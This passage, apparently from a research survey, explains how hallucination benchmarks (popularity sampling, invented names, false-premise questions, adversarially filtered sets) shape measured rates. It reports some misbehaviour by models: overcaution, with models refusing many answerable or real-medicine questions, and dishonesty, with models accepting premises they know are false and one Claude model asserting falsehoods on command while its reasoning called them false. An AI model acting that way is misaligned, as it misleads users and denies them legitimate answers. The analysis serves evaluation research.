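Li checked which measures best predict whether models know a fact. In a subset of 78 questions, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.50 over a larger set. For computer scientists, the correlation with citation counts was 0.58. At similar citation counts, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with unusual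 names. Shared names also cause problems for other obscure subjects. English Wikipedia has articles on eight different Colorado Rivers, so a model can give an answer that is true of a different river from the one in the question.

*KGHaluBench* combines six measures, including page views, links and article length, into one score. The ranking therefore depends less on any one measure, but all six describe the subject as a whole, and a famous subject can have obscure facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning only the subject no longer predicted accuracy when few documents mentioned the subject and the answer together.

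### Question type and answer format

A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them give the year it opened. Li found that models did 4 percentage points better on names than on founding years for the least prominent subjects, and 26 points better for the most prominent. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years and to under 1% of questions about capitals. A tester who asked for the capitals of well-known countries and the founding years of little-known towns would mostly be measuring the effect of question type.

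Some answers are also easy to guess. In PopQA, a subject's popularity made little difference to accuracy on questions about its country, because a model can often guess the country from the subject's name.

Testers can control for this by asking the same kinds of question about every group, as Sun and colleagues did. *CommonWhy* (2026), which tests everyday reasoning about causes, goes further by basing its questions about popular and obscure subjects on the same set of reasoning rules. Every model still did worse on the obscure subjects.

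The answer format can hide or create differences. Calderon and colleagues asked about facts in the order in which Wikipedia states them and in reverse, such as where the band Oasis played its first show and which band first played at that club. Of the facts it could supply from the passage, GPT-5 recalled 83% in the original order and 74% in reverse when it did not reason first. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a model-written biography were more often wrong than early ones, so the requested length can also affect the rate.

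### The share of real questions about obscure subjects

How much this affects ordinary users depends on w_k, the share of their questions about obscure subjects. Sun and colleagues noted that the query logs of major chatbots and search engines are not public. Published figures on web searches are incomplete and confusing.

Ahrefs' *Long-tail Keywords*, a guide from a company that sells search data, reports that almost 93% of the US search terms in its database get fewer than 10 searches a month. Search Engine Land's *Surprising data* describes a study by SparkToro and Datos in which terms with fewer than 11 searches a month made up 3.6% of searches. The figures differ mainly because Ahrefs counts each distinct term once, while SparkToro and Datos weight each term by how often people searched for it. Their study covered 332 million searches for about 320,000 distinct terms, according to Tech.co's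 *Study*. Of those terms, 148 accounted for 15% of the searches.

The 3.6% figure is too low for searches as a whole because Datos supplied only terms with at least 100 searches over 21 months, or about five a month, which excludes the rarest. Ahrefs also cites Google's figure that about 15% of each day's searches have never been made before. Nearly all of those must be rare.

But rare wording does not imply a rare subject. A long, oddly phrased question about the Eiffel Tower could easily be new to Google, so neither 3.6% nor 15% estimates w_k for long-tail topics. Wording is an even worse guide to how rare a subject is with chatbots, because people often type whole paragraphs. WildHallucinations, a test built from public chat logs, looked at the subjects of conversations instead.

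### Which mix to test

Wikipedia traffic at least records interest in subjects, so it can show how much oversampling the tail inflates a result. In Braslavski and colleagues' set of disasters, the head, torso and tail each receive a third of page views, but the tail contains 89% of the disasters. Wikipedia did not support 34% of GPT-5's claims about the full set. Giving the three groups equal weight, as page views would, lowers this to 21% for the same model and answers. The 34% figure would therefore probably overstate the error rate for everyday questions about disasters considerably.

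Sampling by popularity also leaves out most obscure subjects. A third of all page views for rivers go to 81 rivers, so a test that followed page views would ask a third of its questions about those 81. More than 90% of the rivers in Wikidata have no English Wikipedia article and could not appear in the test. People who live near one of those rivers may have more reason to ask about it than about the Yangtze. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, adds that people often ask models about obscure subjects because they lack the knowledge to check the answer. Errors about obscure subjects may therefore do more harm, even if there are fewer of them in total.

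A single overall rate can't serve both purposes. Testers who publish a rate for each popularity group let readers apply whatever weights suit them.

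## Tests that use invented names and false premises

A *fictitious entity* is a person, place, work or product that does not exist but is named in a question as if it did. It is the extreme case of a long-tail topic, because no training document describes it. A *false-premise question* assumes something untrue. Questions about fictitious entities are false-premise questions because they assume that the entity exists, but many false premises concern real things. For example, the question "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" falsely assumes that she discovered it.

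Questions about things that don't exist are easy to grade. A grader has to look up the facts to check an answer about an obscure river, but any description of an invented bookstore's stock is false. These questions also reverse the usual incentive to guess. No guess about the bookstore can be right, so a model gets a perfect score by declining every time.

### Inventing names and checking them

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) invented names in two ways for *HalluLens*. For the first set, they took species names from a taxonomic database with over 145,000 records and drug names from a list of 250,000 medicines, then swapped words between names to create new ones such as *Penapis lusitanica*, supposedly an animal. They checked the new names against the same sources and wrote 2,000 prompts for each of four categories (animals, plants, bacteria and medicines).

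For the second set, the researchers asked language models to invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models often recognised that names they had invented were made up, so the researchers rotated three models through the task, with two proposing names and the third combining them. They searched the web to check that the names were unused, and ended up with 1,950 prompts.

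Neither check proves that a name is invented. The database covers only a fraction of the roughly two million species that biologists have named, and a small shop may have no web page. If a name were real, a model that correctly described what it refers to would be marked as hallucinating. But two words swapped at random will rarely match a real species, so such errors probably have little effect on the rates.

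The prompts used ten wordings, each asking for information about the thing as if it existed. The language model Llama-3.1-70B then classified each reply by whether it treated the thing as real. The share of replies that did is the *false acceptance rate*. The model's classifications matched human judgements 95% of the time.

This rate counts a cautious false sentence the same as a page of invented detail. When asked about *Koponeniella brandegeei*, an invented plant, a Claude model replied that it was a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that it could not confidently say more. This reply is a hallucination, but it would give a reader less false information than most of the other hallucinations.

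### Results on invented names

The table shows false acceptance rates, as percentages of questions, for six of the 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested. All of them date from 2024.

| Model | Mixed names | Generated names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 19 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 91 | 76 |

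All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than generated ones, so the overall rate depends on how the two sets are weighted. Bang and colleagues weighted them equally, which gives GPT-4o a rate of 42%. Pooling all 9,950 prompts would have given more weight to the mixed names, which are the larger set, and raised the rate to 57% for the same answers.

### How a model recognises a name

A model needs some way of telling that it doesn't know a name before it can decline a question about an invented person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate components called *features*, and found features that indicate whether the model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. Artificially changing these features changed how readily the chat version of the model refused to answer.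 The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, which suggests that post-training made use of an existing mechanism.

Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The model refuses by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features activate and the model answers "basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented person, nothing suppresses the refusal and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

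The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but knows too little about the person. When the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write.

An invented name made of familiar parts could cause the same kind of misfire. The word *lusitanica*, meaning "Portuguese", occurs in the names of many real species. In *Koponeniella brandegeei*, the second word refers to T. S. Brandegee, a botanist who collected plants in Mexico, so Claude probably inferred its answer about Mexico from the name. A model can infer much less from an odd brand name such as JetPrintIMIO, another HalluLens invention.

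This would explain why models accepted more mixed names, but HalluLens can't confirm it because the two sets also differ in subject. There are so many obscure species that an unfamiliar one is believable, whatever its name. A better test would use one subject and vary only how familiar the parts of the name are.

### Correcting, abstaining or going along

A model can respond to a false premise in three ways. If asked when Curie discovered uranium, it might accept the premise and give a year, which would be a hallucination. It might correct the premise and explain that Martin Klaproth identified uranium in 1789 and that Curie discovered polonium and radium. Or it might abstain, which avoids a hallucination but leaves the user's mistake uncorrected.

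Tests differ in how they score abstention. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, counts both abstaining and correcting the false premise as appropriate. Cancer-Myth, a test about patients' misconceptions, measures how often models correct the premise. A model that abstained on every question would therefore get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

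A model can also go along with a false premise for different reasons. When a name is invented, the model has no relevant knowledge, and the test is whether it notices this. In the Curie and uranium example, most models know the facts and would state them if asked directly, so the failure is in applying the knowledge.

### Early sets of false-premise questions

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers published three question sets that later work still uses. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains questions from online information-seeking forums, with annotations that identify and correct the false presuppositions. One person asked how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, wrongly assuming that the two forces act on the same object. The systems of the time were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed, but struggled to judge whether the presupposition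 was true, largely because they had trouble finding relevant evidence.

Kim, Htut and colleagues (2022), in *(QA)²*, tested systems on queries that people had typed into a search engine, some with questionable assumptions and some without.

The third set, FalseQA, contains 2,365 questions with false premises, such as how many eyes the sun has, along with corrected versions. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) had people write them for *Won't Get Fooled Again*. They concluded that models already had the knowledge to rebut such questions but needed training examples to use it.

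Questions written specifically for a test can be labeled inconsistently. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) used 687 answerable and 687 unanswerable questions from FalseQA. One question, about how to light and put out a fire at the same time, appeared in both groups. The paper does not present its FalseQA results as coming from a clean external benchmark.

A larger problem is that constructed questions may be recognisable by their style. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared CREPE with SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions differ from its answerable ones in genre and vocabulary. It measured how well various signals separate sound questions from faulty ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores reached 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware. On 1,000 CREPE questions, half of them with false presuppositions, the best signal came from the models' internal activity and scored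 only about 0.7. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored at most 0.67.

The models in this experiment answered CREPE's false-premise questions as fluently as its sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84, so it rated most of both as acceptable. A model could therefore do very well on obviously absurd questions and still miss the misconceptions people actually have. Constructed questions here make a model look better than natural ones do.

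### Medicine, law and the user's tone

Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Communications Medicine*, tested false premises in medicine, where errors can do serious harm. They wrote 300 descriptions of patients, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that does not exist. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their responses. A prompt that told the models to use only clinically validated information lowered the average from 66% to 44%. These are worst-case rates, elicited by including an invented detail in every description. A doctor is unlikely to make up a disease, but a misspelled test name in a patient's notes might have a similar effect.

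Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, wrote 585 questions that a cancer patient might ask, each with a false presupposition that physicians had checked. In a version of the paper that covers GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, no model corrected more than 43% of the presuppositions. The researchers built the set by looking for questions that models handled badly, so the same models would probably do better on a random sample of patients' misconceptions.

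Legal research tools search collections of cases and statutes before answering, which should help them detect a false premise. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested several of these tools with 202 questions. One question asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 US Supreme Court decision on same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI did not correct this error and gave further false information about the case.

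Only 22 of the 202 questions had false premises. Another 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or period, and 30 asked for simple facts. Across all 202, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. The false premises can't account for most of Westlaw's errors. Even if its tool hallucinated on all 22 of those questions, it also hallucinated on about a quarter of the other 180.

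*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets covering many kinds of question that call for abstention, including those with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and training models to reason made them worse at it by 24% on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result shows why a model's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how it will handle a faulty question.

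A model's response to a false claim can also depend on how the user words the question. Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, included dubious claims in its Phare benchmark (2025) and varied how sure the user sounded. Some models were up to 15% less likely to debunk a claim when the user stated it confidently, for instance as something a teacher had taught them, than when the user wondered about it. Instructions to be concise also lowered models' resistance to hallucination, by 20% in the worst case. Giskard's explanation is that correcting a false premise, such as the one in "Briefly tell me why Japan won World War II", takes more words than accepting it.

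Auditors of chatbots' news answers make use of such effects when they include leading prompts alongside neutral ones.

### Tests of models from 2026

Current results vary widely between models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* tested the on-device model on 110 false-premise questions, many about things that don't exist. The model made up answers to 69% of them (95% interval 60 to 77). On the same questions, the rates for comparable small models were about 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model.

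Among larger models, Anthropic's system cards for Claude describe these tests in the most detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test that asks the model about each false premise twice, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once in a question that assumes the premise is true ("How is X usually applied?"). The *honesty rate* is the share of premises that the model rejects both times. In its earlier card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes a model as dishonest if it rejects a premise when asked directly but goes along with it when a question assumes it, because the model is accepting something that conflicts with its own knowledge.

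Asking about a false premise both directly and indirectly can separate two kinds of failure. If a model accepts the premise both times, it is probably wrong about the fact. If it accepts the premise only when asked indirectly, it can recognize the error but does not correct the user. The honesty rate combines these failures, so a low rate could come from either.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty rates of 80% for that model, 76% for Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures are not comparable with those in earlier cards. Two later models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, scored higher than Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 scored highest. If the questions stayed the same, both should be above 80%.

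The models rank differently when the false premise is a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem. The user proposes the wrong answer, either neutrally or with pressure to accept it, and Anthropic measures how often the model still reaches the right one. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equal, and both did better than Opus 4.8. A model must solve the problem to pass, so this version partly measures ability in science and mathematics.

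A prompt can also contain a false premise about the conversation itself. Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that mention an attachment, an earlier conversation or some other item that isn't there. The right response is to ask for the missing item. Mythos 5 asked for it or otherwise avoided inventing it in 82% of cases, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview and 91% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 is generally more inclined to attempt an answer. That tendency gave it more correct answers on tests of factual knowledge, but here it raised the fabrication rate to 18%, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview.

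Mythos 5 did much better when it had to admit not knowing something. Anthropic asked for the exact command to run a software tool that was absent from the training data, and gave the model no way to look it up. Mythos 5 never made up an answer. In another version, the model could check with tools, and the user quoted a slightly wrong command from a teammate. Mythos 5 often ran the command without questioning it and fixed the problem afterwards, and it was more likely to do this than Opus 4.8.

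Anthropic's next system cards, for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, omit the false-premise test but still include MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other Claude models since Mythos Preview, mainly because it more often obeyed system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) to assert falsehoods, for example that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning described the claims as false but harmless. MASK therefore doesn't replace the discontinued test, because it measures obedience more than whether a model notices a user's honest mistake.

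### How often people ask such questions

The hallucination rate for a typical user depends on how many real prompts contain false premises. Yu and colleagues found false presuppositions in 25% of the questions they examined from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things that puzzle them. Someone who is puzzled may well be starting from a false belief, so the share is probably lower in everyday questions about opening times or recipes.

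Search queries give a second, rougher estimate. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) attributed about 21% of the unanswerable queries in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, to presuppositions that could not be verified. Around half of all the queries have no answer in the Wikipedia page that annotators were given, so about 10% of all the queries would contain such presuppositions. But an unverifiable presupposition isn't necessarily false, and the set contains only queries phrased as questions. *(QA)²* can't provide an estimate, because its makers chose how many questionable assumptions to include.

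Neither figure applies directly to chatbots. People often ask chatbots to edit a text or write code, and many of those requests contain no factual premise that matters. But people also write longer messages to chatbots than they would type into a search engine, and three paragraphs of background leave many more places for a mistake.

People must accidentally ask about nonexistent things more often than the artificial names in tests suggest. They misremember book titles, misspell the names of medicines, and ask about software settings they assume exist. They may also paste in a reference that another chatbot made up. Forgetting to attach a file is an ordinary mistake, so Anthropic's missing-item prompts may be closer to real use than questions about *Penapis lusitanica*.

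Suppose a model goes along with 20% of false premises. This alone would produce 5 hallucinated answers per 100 prompts if a quarter of prompts contained a false premise, but only 0.4 if 2% did. Uncertainty about how often people ask such questions therefore matters more than the differences between most leading models on the test.

The share of questions with false premises also varies between people. Yu and colleagues note that false presuppositions are especially common when someone asks about an unfamiliar topic. A newly diagnosed patient is more likely than an oncologist to start from a misconception, and less likely to notice when the answer repeats it. False premises may also be more common in questions about obscure subjects, where models have less information and are less able to correct them. If so, a test that varied only obscurity or only the truth of the premise would miss some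 of the errors that people new to a topic encounter.

### When a model doubts too much

A model that rejected every premise would get a perfect score on a test in which every premise is false, but it would be useless. Testers therefore need *controls*, which are similar questions with true premises.

The HalluLens results show a trade-off between rejecting invented names and answering real questions. Llama-3.1-405B did best on invented names, but on a separate set of short questions that Wikipedia answers, it refused 57% and answered 32% correctly. GPT-4o accepted far more invented names but refused only 4% of the Wikipedia questions and answered 53% correctly. The same trade-off appears between two versions of one Llama model. From Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, refusals of answerable questions fell from 52% to 20% and correct answers rose from 30% to 40%, but false acceptance of mixed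 names rose from 41% to 67%.

Refusing more often doesn't always help. Claude 3 Sonnet refused as many Wikipedia questions as Llama-3.1-405B, yet it accepted five times as many mixed names. The Gemma models refused to discuss invented medicines, but they also refused to discuss real ones, so their success on the invented names doesn't show whether they could tell the two apart.

The Wikipedia questions are not ideal controls because they ask for precise details, such as a film's rank in a critics' survey, that a model might not retain from training. Bang and colleagues call refusals to answer these questions false because the information was probably in the training data, but in some cases the model may have been unable to answer correctly. A closer match for "Tell me about the animal *Penapis lusitanica*" would be the same request about an equally obscure real species.

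*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* included 150 answerable questions as controls, which make its 69% fabrication rate easier to interpret. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of these questions, so it was almost never too cautious and answered nearly everything.

Developers who try to make a model catch false premises can easily make it object to sound questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes general question answering worse. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine. They optimised the model's instructions, which raised the share of false presuppositions it handled correctly to 80%. But the model then also found fault with 41% of 150 control questions that physicians had judged sound, and its results on other medical tests fell by 10%.

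The two error rates can be combined once the share of false premises is known. Let w be that share, f the rate at which a model goes along with false premises, and g the rate at which it wrongly challenges true ones. The share of questions it mishandles is

wf + (1 − w)g

With the optimised instructions, f is 20% and g is 41%. If 5 patients in 100 asked a question with a false presupposition, the model would fail to correct 1 of them and wrongly challenge 39 of the other 95. Failing to correct is the more serious error, since an uncorrected myth about cancer could lead someone to refuse treatment, while an unnecessary correction might only confuse or annoy them. Even so, a test that reported only that the model corrected 80% of false presuppositions would make the instructions look like a clear improvement.

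True premises are hardest to recognise when they are new. The training data for Mythos 5.1 ended in June 2026, and Anthropic published its system card on September 1. From the day of release, users could ask about at least two months of events and products that were not in the training data. Without web search, the model has no reliable way to tell a new product from an invented one, so the honest reply to a question about either is that it has no information about the product. An answer that the product doesn't exist would count as correct on a test made up of invented names, but would be a hallucination if the product were real.

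## Question sets built from questions that models get wrong

Besides inventing names, test makers can make a test difficult through *adversarial selection*, which means trying candidate questions on a model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Some ask people to write new questions until the model fails, while others filter a large existing collection. Both methods produce a set of selected prompts, and the hallucination rate on that set is an elicited worst-case rate.

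### Sets filtered by failure

Lin, Hilton and Evans built *TruthfulQA* (2021) to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They tried their questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw out most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 using what they had learned, without trying them on the model. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the 817 questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The theory about rarely stated facts doesn't explain these errors, because training text repeats popular misconceptions many times.

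OpenAI used a looser filter for SimpleQA in 2024. The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if none of the four was wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% of the 4,326 finished questions correctly.

Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) built *HaluEval-Wild* from real chats that ChatGPT users had shared online. They used Alpaca, a small early model, to filter for difficult queries and kept 500. GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated on about 19% of these queries and Alpaca on 99%. Alpaca was a weak model, but using it to filter the queries also raised its rate considerably. Because the queries were selected for difficulty, the 19% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT's users encountered a hallucination.

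A filter can also use several answers to each question. According to Bang and colleagues, HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions in five fields, was built by comparing the meanings of models' responses and keeping the questions most likely to cause hallucinations.

### How filtering distorts a comparison

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer 100 of 1,000 candidate questions wrongly. Any two of them share 40 of their errors, and all three share 25. The table shows their hallucination rates, as percentages of questions, when a test maker keeps only some of the candidates.

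| Questions kept | Number | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Those A got wrong | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Those A or B got wrong | 160 | 63 | 63 | 34 |
| Those both A and B got wrong | 40 | 100 | 100 | 63 |

On the set built from A's failures, A's measured hallucination rate is two and a half times B's, although the two models are equally accurate overall. If B is A's successor, its developer could report that the hallucination rate fell from 100% to 40% when overall accuracy had not improved. No successor can do worse than A on this set, and any successor that gets even one question right will appear better. The same applies when a developer tests a new model on conversations in which users flagged an older model's errors.

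Filtering with both A and B treats those two equally but favors C, which was not used in the selection. It also leaves every rate far above 10%.

The size of the distortion depends on how similar the models' errors are. If two models have the same error rate q over all candidates, and the correlation between their errors is φ, then the second model's rate on the first model's failures is

q + φ(1 − q)

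In the example, q is 0.1 and φ is one third, which gives 40%. If the errors were unrelated, φ would be zero and B's rate would be 10%. Models from the same company probably make more similar errors than models from different companies, because they learn from much of the same text. Filtering a question set with one company's model may therefore make that company's other models look worse than equally accurate models from competitors.

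Chance adds a further distortion, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A question that A gets wrong half the time may enter the set because A failed it when the test maker tried it, but A will still get it right on half of later attempts. Running A again, unchanged, would then produce a rate below 100%, which could look like progress.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered tests of language understanding with 18 different models. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model did the filtering. They also found that two sets of questions written by people to fool a particular model lowered that model's score disproportionately.

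A question set depends less on any one model if several models had to fail for a question to be included. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against simulated worlds, limits one of its hard subsets to 12 conditions in which at least five models hallucinated at least 20% of the time. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average rate on this subset, 15.5%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning had 17.1%. These rates still apply only to conditions that the testers chose for their difficulty.

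A test maker who keeps the discarded questions can correct the distortion. In the example, B is wrong on 40% of the 100 questions that A failed and on 60 of the other 900, or 6.7%. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the candidate questions gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 6.7% = 10%, which is B's true rate on all 1,000. Running models on a random sample of the discarded questions would be enough for an estimate. The corrected rate still applies only to the candidate questions, which may differ greatly from what people ask.

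### Mistakes in the answer key

Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. If a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong reference answers, and a model gets 10% of the other 980 wrong. The filter keeps those 98 questions, along with all 20 faulty ones if the model never matches a wrong reference answer. The share of faulty questions then rises from 2% to 17%.

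Phang and colleagues found a related problem in their filtered tests, which contained a disproportionate share of questions whose answers human annotators disagreed about. The comparison between models therefore depended heavily on the questions with the least certain answers.

OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had errors. These errors matter little when a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, as GPT-5-thinking does without web search. With web search, it answers 95.1% correctly, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). At most 4.9% of its answers can then be wrong, so faulty questions could account for more than half of its errors.

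In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google published *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned version of SimpleQA. They removed duplicates and questions with unreliable answers, balanced the topics and cut the set to 1,000 questions. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The cleaned set is more reliable, but its questions still aren't representative, because they all came from a collection that OpenAI had filtered for questions that models got wrong.

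### Why test makers want hard questions

Test makers select difficult questions because easy ones no longer distinguish between strong models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) give this as their reason for creating Humanity's Last Exam. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reports that models exceeded 90% accuracy on popular tests. Experts contributed the exam's 2,500 questions, and the makers tried each one on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). Models scored low when the exam was released partly because of this rule.

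The exam mainly measures accuracy, but makers of hallucination tests face the same problem. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they hallucinate, replaced its test set after too many models clustered near the top.

A tester who only wants to know which of two models has more specialist knowledge gets a clearer answer from a harder set with the same number of questions. If the models get 1% and 2% of an easier set wrong, the tester should expect 10 and 20 errors in 1,000 questions. That difference is less than twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so it could plausibly be due to chance. If the models get 30% and 40% of a harder set wrong, the expected difference over 1,000 questions is nearly five standard errors.

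In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to adversarial selection, which keeps the questions that a model gets wrong. They accept that existing tests leave too little room for improvement, but argue that this method guarantees low scores without ensuring that the test measures the intended ability. It can remove whole kinds of question that the ability requires because the model used for filtering already handles them well. A later model could then get worse at those questions without the test detecting it. Bowman and Dahl want benchmarks to have valid tasks, reliable answers and enough questions to detect small differences, and choosing questions that a current model gets wrong provides none of these.

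A difficult question set can rank models well if the filtering used no models from the developers being compared, or if it used a broad panel of models. But the set can't measure how often models hallucinate for typical users, however many questions it contains.

### Difficult subjects instead of known failures

A test can be hard even when its questions are not filtered by whether models get them wrong. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues chose four fields in which little-known details are common and errors have serious consequences. They collected 250 questions each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. Some of the programming questions encourage models to invent answers. For example, one asks for five Scala libraries that perform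 a specialised task, and a model that can name only three might make up two more.

Each of these 950 questions starts a conversation in which a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so the tested model gives three responses. It is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims. In the first three fields, the grader samples five claims from each response and checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, the grader looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and counts hallucinations by response rather than by claim.

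The table shows results from February 2026 for some of the models. The first three columns give percentages of claims, and the last gives percentages of responses.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 47 | 87 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 |
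| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 84 | 86 | 32 |

Fan and colleagues average the four fields to get an overall rate of 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 without search and 30% with it, the lowest in their study. Those averages combine shares of claims with a share of responses, so neither is a rate per claim or per response.

Without browsing, GPT-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 87% on research questions, while OpenAI reported 1.1% for the same model's claims about broad concepts. Much of the difference must come from the demand for citations. A model without search has to recall both a paper and its contents, and a true statement attached to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination, so the 87% is not the share of claims that were false.

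Search mostly solved the problem of invented sources, reducing the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7% on research questions. But the cited source still didn't support 29.5% of its claims, or 52% of those made by GPT-5.2-thinking with search. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The grader also agreed with human annotators on only 88% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim.

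Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the fields that required citations but fell in programming, probably because the user's requests became narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again later in the conversation. A test that uses a new conversation for each question would not detect these effects.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they asked short questions about little-known artworks and papers, then asked identically worded questions about fictitious ones. Models hallucinated more about the real items and abstained more about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves just enough traces in the training text to make a model guess. If so, a model's success at rejecting invented names could overstate how well it handles obscure real ones.

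### Filtering for research agents

A *deep research agent* is a system that plans a series of web searches, reads what it finds and writes a report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran two such agents, gpt-researcher and MiroThinker, on queries from three existing benchmarks. They took the 25 queries with the worst average score from each benchmark, which gave them 75 of the 100 queries in their test, DeepHalluBench.

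That score is the average of four measures. One is the share of claims that are unsupported or cite the wrong source. The others cover ignoring useful search results, departing from the user's request, and building on earlier hallucinations. A query could therefore enter the set because the probes ignored useful search results, even if their reports contained few false statements.

Zhan and colleagues made the other 25 queries by taking answerable questions and changing a detail, such as a date, so that nothing could satisfy all the conditions. They checked by hand that the available evidence gave no answer. These queries resemble false-premise questions because they assume that something fits the description.

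The table shows the percentage of claims the grader judged fabricated (unsupported by anything the agent had retrieved) or misattributed (citing a retrieved document that doesn't support the claim).

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Perplexity | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Qwen | 11 | 11 | 23 |
| Grok | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Salesforce | 11 | 21 | 32 |

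The probes are not among the six agents, so the filter doesn't directly penalise any of them. Using two probes also reduces the risk of selecting queries that are difficult for only one system. But the selection probably raised all six rates, and Zhan and colleagues describe the set as a stress test. The ranking also depends on the measure. Salesforce's agent has the highest total, but it fabricated a smaller share of its claims than OpenAI's did.

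### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

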